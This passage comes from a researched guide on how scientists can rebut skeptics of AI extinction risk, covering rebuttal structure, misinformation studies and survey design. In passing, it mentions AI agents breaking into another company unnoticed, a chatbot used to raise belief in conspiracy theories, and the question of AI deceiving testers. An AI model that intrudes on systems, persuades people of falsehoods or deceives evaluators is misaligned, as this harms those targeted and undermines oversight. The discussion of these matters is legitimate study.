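and the reply does more good than harm when p is greater than c / (b + c). If b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the threshold is

0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 25%

so the reply pays once more than a quarter of its readers know the claim. Both values are assumptions. The 0.3 is close to what a single type of rebuttal achieved in Erfurt, which is generous for a reply to a book. The 0.1 is pessimistic, since the experiments on unfamiliar claims found no harm on average.

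The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. If the reply is weaker and b is only 0.1, half the readers must already know the claim. If instead the harm to newcomers is 0.02, about 6% is enough. If there is no harm, any reply that helps someone does more good than harm, and the scientist only has to decide whether it is worth her time.

The effect of a reply depends on what share of the people who see it know the claim, so the choice of outlet can change the decision. With the original values, a reply in a national newspaper where 10% of readers know the claim has an average effect of −0.06. The same reply on a podcast that interviewed the author last week, where 90% of listeners know the claim, has an average effect of 0.26. A scientist who decides that a claim is too obscure to answer in the newspaper may still have a good reason to write to the podcast.

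## Writing and delivering an answer

Suppose a podcast has invited a scientist to answer the claim that AI companies invented the danger, and most listeners have already heard the claim. She still has to decide what to say first, how much to concede and how polite to be. Most of the evidence on these choices again comes from other subjects, such as vaccines, genetically modified food and climate change.

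### The parts of a reply

Six steps cover most cases:

1. Concede whatever the author gets right.
2. State the relevant fact, with enough detail for readers to check it.
3. Name the disputed claim once, in the author's own words.
4. Explain the error. If the claim is a forecast, explain why you weigh the evidence differently.
5. Say what remains uncertain.
6. Disclose your own interests.

The evidence on whether conceding points helps persuade people is mixed. A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that messages were slightly more persuasive when they mentioned and answered opposing arguments than when they left them out, but slightly less persuasive when they mentioned them without answering. A pure concession is closer to the second kind, so it may make an answer slightly less persuasive. A scientist should still concede a true point, both because it is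 true and because readers who know it may stop trusting someone who denies it.

There is better evidence for stating the fact in detail. Detailed corrections worked better than brief ones in Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis, and people who read about the warehouse fire relied less on the false cause once they were given another cause. A good answer to the claim that nobody was trying to build AGI in 2018 is therefore "DeepMind and OpenAI both said they were building it," rather than just "That's wrong."

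A reply can name the claim it answers. Readers need to know what the reply is about, and naming the claim did no harm in the later flu vaccine experiments. But repetition makes statements seem truer, so the claim shouldn't be repeated in the headline, the first sentence and the summary. The order of the claim and the fact probably matters little. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared different orders in 2021 and found that whether people got a correction mattered much more than its format.

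In the Erfurt experiments, pointing out bad reasoning helped about as much as giving facts, which supports explaining the error in an argument when there is one.

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with figures such as unemployment statistics. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The result applies only loosely to extinction risk, because there are no comparable data from which to calculate a range. Still, a scientist who gives a probability would probably do better to offer a range with reasons than a single number followed by "but nobody really knows".

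Nobody seems to have tested how disclosing financial interests affects readers' trust in this debate. Disclosure might well make readers trust a scientist less, as when Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her. But skeptics argue so much about money that readers are entitled to know about a scientist's financial interests. These include a salary, shares, a grant from a foundation concerned about AI risk, a book to sell, or a career that would shrink if the danger turned out to be small.

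### One claim, three replies

In his essay for Prospect, Ball makes a claim short enough to practice answering. He writes that the AI industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate" and exploits a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

Ball complains that journalists treat people in the AI industry as the experts. He doesn't quite say that AI companies imposed the extinction story on everybody else, though plenty of people do say that and a hurried reader could think he does. He himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings.

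A topic rebuttal of the hurried reader's version might go like this:

> The extinction story started outside AI companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, gives much the same warning today. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, about half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

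A technique rebuttal would leave out the history:

> This argument judges a warning by who gains from it. Dentists earn more when people worry about their teeth, but they didn't invent tooth decay, and their income isn't evidence of whether you have it. AI companies may well use the extinction story, but to show that it's false, you need a reason that would still hold if they made no money from it.

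A reply that concedes the valid part can include all six steps:

> Philip Ball is right that reporters rely too heavily on people inside AI companies, and that critics such as Emily Bender deserve more than a token paragraph. AI also does harm today unrelated to extinction. But Bostrom set out the danger in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio warn about it now. The industry has helped "to set the terms of debate", as Ball says, but that doesn't show that the industry imposed the story or that the story is false. The story's age doesn't show that it's true, either. Researchers disagree widely about the danger, and I don't know of anyone who has measured how far companies shaped the coverage. A foundation that worries about AI pays for part of my research, so you may want to compare what I say with the views of people who have no ties to such funders.

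The topic rebuttal is the easiest to check and to say on the radio. It would work well against a caller who thinks OpenAI invented the warnings. Against Ball it is close to a straw man, since he had already said that the warnings were old. A well-informed opponent would also object that DeepMind existed before Bostrom's book came out.

Readers can follow the technique rebuttal without knowing anything about AI, and they can use the same reasoning when somebody dismisses a skeptic for having investments. The rebuttal applies to one sentence of Ball's, where he says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", because showing that journalists frame a question badly doesn't answer it. But Ball never says that the industry's profits prove the warnings false, so a scientist who uses the rebuttal against him accuses him of more than he wrote.

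The conceding reply is more than twice as long as either of the others, and an editor cutting it for television might keep only the first sentence. But it is the best of the three for a written answer to Ball's essay, because it is the only one that addresses what he claimed. The Erfurt experiments didn't test a reply that concedes half the case, so whether it would persuade more readers is unknown.

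In October, Alexander (2026) published a full-length topic rebuttal, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He first separates three stories that people run together: that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that only big companies can meet. Separating them is good practice because each needs different evidence. He then argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

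He overstates the result when he calls all three stories "clearly false". People can give a warning sincerely for years and later find it useful. The survey he cites shows that many academics are worried, but the figures he gives don't compare academics with company employees, so they can't show that academics are "just as concerned".

Insiders have offered their own answers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon writes "This is not a marketing stunt" and says that many executives tone down their language for the press. X had counted more than 24 million views of the post by then. It won't reassure anyone who distrusts the industry, because they would have to take an insider's word. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, gives an argument that outsiders could check. He says AI companies discourage current employees from talking about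 extinction, which would be strange if they wanted to spread the story. That is evidence against a simple marketing plot. But a company could also discourage employees from talking because it wants to control the message, not suppress it, and Amodei did publish his own long warning.

### "Fake expert" and "denier"

A technique rebuttal can easily turn into name-calling. Researchers who study climate misinformation often warn about "fake experts". Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2022), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, quote a definition of fake experts as spokespeople who convey "the impression of expertise without possessing any relevant scientific expertise". They apply this definition to signatories of the Leipzig Declaration, a skeptical statement on climate change, who had ties to the fossil fuel industry or qualifications in unrelated fields.

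The label "fake expert" makes sense there because everyone can name the relevant field, but no single field covers AI extinction. Pinker's knowledge of psychology is relevant to whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and Marx's reporting on technology companies is relevant to how they behave. A strict critic could also call Hinton a fake expert when he talks about engineered viruses. It is fairer and more useful to readers to say what a person knows and what the claim requires, for example, "She is an expert on language, and this is a question about computer security."

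"Denier" is worse, because there is no established finding on extinction risk to deny. A scientist who calls an honest skeptic a denier has herself said something false, and the skeptic can spend the rest of the exchange correcting it.

### Warning the audience first

Broadcasters can also change how a program presents the evidence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two ways of doing this with 887 people across three laboratory experiments. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against dysomeria, the invented disease from the earlier Erfurt experiments. Three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers in some versions, and five advocates faced one denier in others.

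Outnumbering the deniers made no detectable difference, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. A short text before the program did help. It was about the false-balance effect, the mistaken impression that two positions have equal support because a program gives them equal coverage. Participants who read it lost less confidence in vaccination, whether or not an advocate answered the denier. The researchers limit this conclusion to highly educated people, such as university students.

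This warning costs a broadcaster almost nothing, but it would mislead viewers of a debate about AI extinction because it works by telling them that one side has far more evidence, which isn't true here. An honest equivalent would tell viewers how widely AI researchers disagree. The original warning would suit a program about a plainly false claim, such as the idea that the industry invented the danger.

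Inoculation takes the same idea further by warning people about a misleading argument, and showing them what is wrong with a weak form of it, before they meet the full version. In a 2017 American experiment, John Cook and colleagues explained how the tobacco industry had used fake experts, then showed people a misleading text about climate scientists. Without the explanation, the text made supporters of free markets less inclined to accept climate science. The explanation protected them, though the effects were small.

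Schmid-Petri and Bürger repeated the experiment in Germany with 629 people in four groups, who saw the inoculation, the misleading text, both or neither. Neither text had much effect on any of five attitudes. This is a weak test of inoculation because the misleading text did little damage to protect against. Participants also already accepted climate science strongly, averaging 4.24 on a five-point scale, and 63% had a university degree, compared with about 18% of Germans.

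A much larger study is harder to dismiss. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti et al., 2024) tested six inoculations on 6,816 people. This time the disinformation lowered belief in climate change and made people less favorable to action against it, and the inoculations gave almost no protection. Several of them stressed points such as the scientific consensus or trust in scientists instead of exposing a trick, so the study doesn't rule out that the kind Cook used could work, but it is a good reason not to expect much.

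Using inoculation on AI extinction also raises a question of fairness. Teaching people to resist a false claim about vaccines leaves them better informed, but teaching them to resist Thorstad's objection to the argument about power-seeking would make them worse at judging an open question. A scientist could fairly warn an audience about a bad argument that both sides use: "You'll hear people defend AI, and attack it, by telling you who makes money. Ask them what other reasons they have."

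### Tone, and talking to one person

A hostile tone does little to weaken a rebuttal. In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) report four experiments, three on vaccination and one on genetically modified food, with 3,226 Americans. Participants read social media discussions in which the science denier, the advocate for science, both or neither was hostile. In most of the combined analyses, hostility changed persuasion by less than 0.2 standard deviations, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect large enough to matter. Both rebuttals and misinformation still persuaded people when they were rude. Leaving the misinformation unanswered had negative effects.

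A scientist who has lost her temper online hasn't necessarily helped the other side. But rudeness gained very little, and it consistently made messages seem less competent. This probably matters more for AI than for vaccines, because a rude doctor can still cite vaccine trials, while someone arguing about extinction relies heavily on readers trusting her judgment.

The most encouraging results so far come from private conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later. The chatbot had each participant's reasons to work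 from, whereas someone writing an article has to guess why readers believe something.

In later experiments, Costello and various colleagues found that most of the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade without using facts, which explains part of the result. In 2026 they also found that a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory could raise belief in it about as much as one arguing against it lowered belief.

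A chatbot could probably correct a reader who thinks nobody was working on AGI in 2018. It is a strange choice for the larger dispute over extinction, where there are fewer settled facts, so the result would depend more on its persuasive skill and less on the truth. Readers who suspect AI companies of manipulating the public also have good reason to object when one of those companies' products tells them otherwise. Nobody appears to have tested this. A person can still copy the chatbot's useful step of asking why someone thinks the risk is exaggerated before answering, because a reader worried about Robert Williams's arrest needs a different reply from one who thinks AI is just code.

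### Starting with jobs and children

Some campaigners think scientists should talk about extinction less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

They offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then make them defensive. People underestimate exponential growth, which makes fast scenarios feel unrealistic. And people respond best to things they can connect with their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but parents can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot. The researchers report that internet searches about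 AI regulation rose when newspapers covered suicides linked to AI.

The researchers say openly that they want the public to demand regulation. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and one works for the communications agency Blue State. The fourth works for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, whose summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, presents the test as support for the same strategy. Their goal and affiliations are no reason to reject the result, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms. But the test measured whether a message might get people to act, not whether it gave them a more accurate view of the risk.

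Trippenbach and colleagues also published their paper in November 2025, when they could still say that three years of extinction warnings had produced no mass mobilization. Ten months later, Coxon's resignation dominated the news. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that this supports their argument, since by September people had a real break-in at Hugging Face to picture. They may be right, but a vivid warning about extinction clearly can get attention when events make it seem relevant.

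A scientist who answers a skeptic by starting with jobs or children usually changes the subject. If Marcus asks how a machine would kill everyone, a paragraph about unemployment doesn't answer his question. It may even concede the argument, because Ball and Bender think jobs, privacy and the power of the companies are what people should be discussing. The industry's political campaigns also move from extinction to jobs, as the midterm advertising showed, and a scientist who does the same is poorly placed to criticize them for it.

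A scientist can answer a skeptic with a near-term harm when it is evidence about a step in the argument for extinction risk. OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents breaking into another company bears directly on whether people will spot a dangerous system in time. Job losses have no direct bearing on that question. Before using an example, she can ask whether it would change the risk estimate of someone who cared only about extinction.

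If a scientist wants strict rules mainly because she fears extinction, but talks only about children because that message tested better, she is hiding her reason from the people she wants to persuade. She is being honest if she cares about both and says so. For example, a campaign for independent safety tests can truthfully tell parents that the tests would help protect their children and might also catch worse dangers.

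### Educating, shaming and steering

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum proposes ways to stop false claims before they spread, several of which concern people with large audiences. He admits that ideas for prevention are more speculative than ideas for correction. Psychologists can test corrections in a laboratory, while prevention depends on institutions and personal connections.

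One is to educate prominent voices, such as scholars, celebrities and journalists, who can pass on what they learn. He warns that they are busy and that many others want their attention. There are signs that this can work. According to thezvi, Congressman Greg Casar became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, before the events of 2026. After Coxon resigned, at least six members of Congress came to a meeting that Soares had arranged with one. An advocate chose these examples, and they show people becoming worried, not necessarily better informed. The members' questions included "How much time do we have?", which nobody can answer.

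"Educate" also implies that the prominent person is ignorant. Pinker was ignorant about the AGI projects, but Marcus and Newport know the technology well and draw a different conclusion from it. A scientist would do better to ask them what evidence would change their minds, and to say what would change hers.

Baum also proposes damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation. That seems right for a company that knowingly lies. For people who write skeptical books it is mostly a bad idea, and not just because of his slogan about Pinker. An author who expects ridicule for having been wrong has a reason never to admit it. Pinker has admitted underestimating language models, and anyone who wants more such admissions should make them easy. On open questions, nobody can yet show who is wrong, so the penalty would fall on whoever is less popular. Skeptics can also use the same tactic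 against people who warn about AI. Yampolskiy's long list of insults shows that this has already happened often, and those who warn about AI have made failed predictions of their own.

Keeping a public record of checkable predictions by both skeptics and worriers is a fairer kind of reputational pressure, because people get credit for being right and lose standing only when they are wrong.

His proposal to steer the media toward questions that are really open has fewer problems. One such question, which he considers important, is whether testers would notice that an AI system was dangerous before it learned to deceive them. A program on that would teach viewers more than another hour on whether AI will kill us all. But scientists don't choose the questions, and editors tend to prefer the one about extinction.

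### Two exchanges from 2026

Zeteo published its pair of essays, one from "each side", in the week after Coxon resigned. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) appeared on 15 September, and Marx's essay followed the next day.

Pairing opposing essays is fair while experts disagree, but these two authors start from different questions. Soares argues that the threat is real and that people must act immediately. Marx opens with Coxon's post and asks whether readers should trust an industry that gives such warnings. A reader can agree with both, because the danger could be real even if the industry is an unreliable source on it. Marx's doubt about motives also doesn't apply to Soares, who works for a nonprofit that wants nobody to build superintelligence.

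Readers might not have known that Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because the editor's note calls him an AI researcher and the co-author of a bestseller but doesn't mention that role. Zeteo also kept most of both essays for paying subscribers, so other visitors saw only the openings, without the arguments. An editor could improve the format by giving both authors the same question, stating their affiliations, and letting each write a short answer to the other.

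Pinker and Alexander answered each other at length. On 20 September, Alexander complained on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and said they reward put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He apologized for any unintended offense and praised Alexander's integrity, but he stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios and said that attacking an idea isn't attacking a person.

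Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing was "dishonorable" and it would be satisfying to watch him "squirm". He then took Pinker's arguments in order, quoting each before answering it. This part is a good model because a skeptical reader can see exactly which step to dispute. For example, when he answered the claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity, he anticipated the objection that mental abilities correlate only in humans, and cited studies that found the same pattern in rats, primates and birds. He then anticipated the objection that this might hold only for animals, and turned to AI models.

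Pinker's admissions about language models and reckless AI companies also narrowed the dispute. IT之家 notes the irony that many people driving the race to release products came from the community that had warned about it. Alexander could have conceded that without weakening his argument.

Both men also put a lot of effort into arguing about honor. In his letter, Pinker discusses at some length whether he had ever insulted anyone, and Alexander promises a section "directly impugning your honor". Schmid and Werner's results suggest that this made neither man much less persuasive, but it gave undecided readers more to read. Quillette estimates that Pinker's September letter takes 8 minutes to read and his second reply, in November, takes 52.

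In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) complains that Alexander and Pinker hardly disagree, since both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants to ban it. This slightly overstates the overlap. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, which goes further than the safety engineering and oversight Pinker asks for. But they do agree on a lot, and if either had listed those points in the first paragraph of his first letter, readers could have seen that the real dispute was about how far and how fast AI will go.

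Pinker described a better format in September when he said that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about who wins over an audience. A bet on extinction is impractical because nobody could collect if it happened, but a scientist and a critic could bet on something nearer, such as the 2030 test of self-copying AI from the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. Both could publish in advance how much each result would change their estimates of extinction risk.

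## Testing whether an answer changed minds

To find out whether a reply changed anyone's mind, someone has to ask its readers questions and decide beforehand which answers would count as success. The number of people who shared the reply or wrote in to agree is a poor measure, because the people most likely to share it are those who already agreed.

### What would count as success

Scientists can judge a reply about AI extinction by whether it leaves readers with fewer false beliefs about checkable facts and with confidence that fits the evidence. A vaccination campaign can count a rise in people's intention to get vaccinated as success, but a rise or fall in fear of AI extinction doesn't show that a reply worked, because nobody knows how much fear is right.

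Asking only about false claims can mislead, because a person who disbelieves everything gets a perfect score. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend asking about true claims as well and measuring discernment:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose readers rate how much they believe claims from 0 to 10. Before reading a reply, they give the true claims an average of 7 and the false ones 5. Afterwards, the averages are 6 and 4. They believe the false claims less, but discernment, the difference between the two averages, is still 2, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false.

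*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. Versions redesigned to avoid this problem did no better. A reply to a skeptical book about AI could likewise lead readers to distrust the book's accurate reports, such as its account of Robert Williams's arrest, along with its mistakes.

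A fair list of claims about AI would include falsehoods that appeal to each side, such as "AI companies invented the danger" and "most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity." If every false claim came from skeptics, a reader who had become certain of doom could look better informed than before.

To check confidence, researchers can ask how likely each claim is to be true and use the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts:

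score = (stated probability − truth)²

The score is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure of a false claim scores 0.81, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25, so being wrong gives a much worse score when a person is sure.

Nobody can grade an estimate of extinction risk this way. Researchers can instead ask readers for a range, the best reason on each side, and what evidence would change their estimate. A reader who goes from "impossible" to "maybe 1 to 20%" and can explain why has probably learned something, and so has one who comes down from 95%. These changes could cancel out in an average, so researchers should report how many people moved in each direction.

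### Belief, concern, policy and action

Someone can come to think extinction is more likely without worrying about it more, or worry more without supporting new rules or doing anything, so researchers need to measure belief, concern, policy support and action separately.

The best demonstration comes from climate change research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured action by letting participants do a tedious number-searching task that paid for planting real trees.

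| Outcome | Most effective approach | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Planting trees | None | None |

Vlasceanu and colleagues found that a different approach worked best for each outcome, and that several approaches reduced tree planting. These also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five approaches increased planting. Anyone who tests a long essay should therefore give the comparison group something equally long to read.

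Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and action across 60 countries (*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, 2024). Liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did (d = 0.35) and supported climate policy more (d = 0.27), but the two groups didn't detectably differ in planting trees.

National polls also show that people can worry about AI without making it a political priority. A study of AI could measure action by giving participants a small bonus and letting them donate some of it to a group working on extinction risk, one working on present harms, or neither. It could also offer them an article by the other side and record who opens it. For a scientist who cares about understanding, an increase in people opening the article would be a better result than an increase in donations.

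### The Harvard book talk

The closest thing to such a test on AI extinction is the survey by Kestin and Soares at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. About 180 people attended. Before the talk, 129 answered questions, and 113 did so afterwards. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the risk, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, and the researchers used each range's midpoint in their calculations.

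| 89 matched participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the event look much more persuasive than the mean does. The median rose by 20 points only because the middle person moved into the next range. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

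Newcomers moved most, with 60% going up and none going down. Two of the ten self-described experts went down and none went up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may be easier to align with human values. But two people are very little evidence, since both would have gone down one time in four if they had moved at random.

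The familiarity question also came after the event. People who were surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little about the subject before. That could make newcomers look easier to persuade even if prior knowledge made no difference.

The event probably caused most of the change in the answers, since little else happens to people during an hour in a lecture hall. But there was no control group, so the survey can't show how much of the change came from the argument and how much from a wish to please the speaker or from answering the same question twice. A similar audience listening to Marcus would have made a useful comparison.

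The result also says little about other people. The audience chose to attend, and about half of it isn't in the matched results. If nobody in the missing half changed their estimate, the average shift across the whole room was

6.4 × 89 / 180 = 3.2 points

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study. The paper discloses his role and discusses most of these limitations. Matching each person's answers also improves on the Munk Debate vote, whose totals don't show how many people switched sides.

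The survey asked no factual questions, so it can't show whether people left better informed. Their average estimate moved further from the mean of 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but those researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development, and they may be wrong. Confidence rose most among people with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. The rise in confidence is harder to welcome, because newcomers who have just spent an hour on a question that divides experts have good reason to feel less sure than they reported, though Kestin and Soares read the rise as a sign of greater clarity.

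### A better test

A scientist could test a reply to a skeptical essay like this:

1. Choose the essay, the reply, and two unrelated articles of about the same length.
2. Recruit people without advertising a study of AI risk. Ask for their views a week or so beforehand, mixed in with questions on other subjects.
3. Randomly assign each person to the skeptical essay, the essay followed by the reply, the reply alone, or neither. Use the unrelated articles to fill the gaps, so that everyone reads two texts.
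4. Publish the questions, the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. Ideally, a skeptic and someone worried about extinction both approve the questions first.
5. Ask about belief, concern, policy support and action, and include the factual claims.
6. Ask again several weeks later, and report how many people dropped out of each group.

Publishing the plan stops researchers from measuring ten things and reporting only the one that improved. Guay and colleagues add that researchers should say in the plan how much weight they give to believing true claims compared with rejecting false ones.

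The four groups allow comparisons that a before-and-after survey doesn't. Ecker and colleagues used the same design in their experiments on unfamiliar claims. The last column comes from the delayed test in their second experiment, where people who had seen neither text rated the false claims at 4.29.

| Comparison | What it measures | Change in belief in false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, compared with neither | The effect of the claim | +0.77 |
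| Claim and correction, compared with claim alone | What the correction does for people who saw the claim | −1.24 |
| Correction alone, compared with neither | Whether the correction spreads the claim | −0.30 |
| Claim and correction, compared with neither | The combined effect of both | −0.47 |

The claim raised belief, and the correction more than reversed the rise. The change of −0.30 was small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign that the correction spread the claim.

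In a test about AI extinction, these numbers would apply only to the factual claims. If people changed their estimates of the risk, that would show only that the texts were persuasive.

A larger study could also vary the delay between the essay and the reply. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) did something similar with headlines in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. They showed people "true" and "false" tags before, during or after reading each headline, and asked for accuracy ratings a week later.

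Testing people right after they read an answer can change their results in a later test. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, showed people a video about misleading posts. Two days later, those who had also taken a test right after the video were still better than a control group at spotting untrustworthy posts (d = 0.42). Those first tested two days later were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). Taking the immediate test seems to have helped people remember the lesson. Ordinary readers aren't tested after an essay, so a good study would test some participants only at the follow-up.

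### How many people it takes

The sample must be large enough to detect an effect of the size the scientist cares about. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Together these give a multiplier of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether extinction is a serious possibility, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

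n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (difference)²

where p is the share who say yes. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, with p set at 0.5:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,570

Four groups of that size come to 6,280 people. For an answer on a scale, with the effect measured in standard deviations, the formula is

n = 2 × 7.85 / d²

For d = 0.3, about what one type of rebuttal achieved in the Erfurt experiments:

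n = 15.7 / 0.09 ≈ 175

Four groups then need 700 people. The first figure is nine times the second because a rise from 50% to 55% is a much smaller effect, equivalent to a d of 0.1. If a reply to a book has the average effect that Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis found for science corrections, d = 0.19, each group needs about 435 people.

The scientist should also allow for dropouts. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022), 88% of participants remained after a month. At that rate, she would have to recruit about 200 people to finish with 175.

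Researchers can use a smaller sample if they also ask for people's views beforehand, because they can then adjust for where each person started. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.7, the 175 falls to about 90.

Researchers need four groups to test whether the reply affects people who read the essay differently from people who didn't. Each group needs about twice as many people as it would in a two-group comparison looking for an effect of the same size, because the result includes the uncertainty in four averages instead of two.

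A scientist who is only giving a talk can still get better evidence than a show of hands. She could randomly assign half the audience to fill out a questionnaire before the talk and the other half to fill out the same one afterwards, so that nobody answers twice. With 90 people in each half, she could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.42. She couldn't rule out that people said they agreed out of politeness, but a follow-up by email a month later would help with that.

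### How fast the effects fade

Most of the evidence suggests that a single correction or warning loses much of its effect within weeks. In the American part of the study by Hoes and colleagues, all the effects, including the added distrust of true claims, had disappeared a week later.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed people for about a month after inoculating them with a text, a game or a video. The text warned about a misleading petition that denies the scientific consensus on climate change, the game taught common misinformation tricks, and the video explained emotional manipulation. The table gives the effects as d.

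| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less in the following three weeks, which is roughly how people forget other things. The video's effect seems to have lasted best, but participants had answered test questions straight after watching it, and Capewell and colleagues found that such testing prolongs the effect.

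Swire-Thompson and colleagues studied corrections directly. They asked 612 Americans about 16 false claims and 16 true ones, told most of them which were which and why, and asked again immediately and a month later. They measured how far each person slid back:

slide = (later belief − immediate belief) / (original belief − immediate belief)

Suppose someone rates her belief in a false claim at 7 out of 10, then at 2 after the correction and at 4 a month later. She has lost (4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 40% of the improvement.

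Forgetting explained most of the slide back toward believing the false claims. Memory of the correction accounted for 66% of the differences between people in how far they slid. Few people remembered the correction but rejected it, and their number hardly changed over the month, while the rate of forgetting quadrupled. Of those who believed the false claims a month later, 57% thought the researchers had told them the claims were true.

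Part of a correction's effect can last. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports two experiments in which belief in false headlines rose again after a correction but stayed lower than among people who had seen no correction. Corrections lasted best when they labeled both the false detail and the true one. The effect of the chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories lasted longer and was still present after two months.

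New misinformation can also undo a correction. *One Dose Is Not Enough* (2023) found this with the World Health Organization's COVID-19 infographics, and Nyhan, Porter and Wood found much the same when skeptical opinion pieces followed science coverage.

Repeating a warning can help. In the text experiment by Maertens and colleagues, people who reread the warning after about a week still showed an effect of 0.48 at 29 days, compared with 0.28 for those who read it once, though the difference could be due to chance. In the video experiment, a reminder worked best when it repeated how the trick works rather than only stressing the danger of misinformation. Scientists can repost a good reply when the claim resurfaces, and should repeat the evidence as well as the conclusion.

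Fading also means that a follow-up needs a larger sample. If a reply has an effect of 0.3 at first and that effect fades as fast as the text's did, about 0.11 will remain a month later. Detecting that takes about 1,200 people in each group, so a study with 175 per group would probably miss it.
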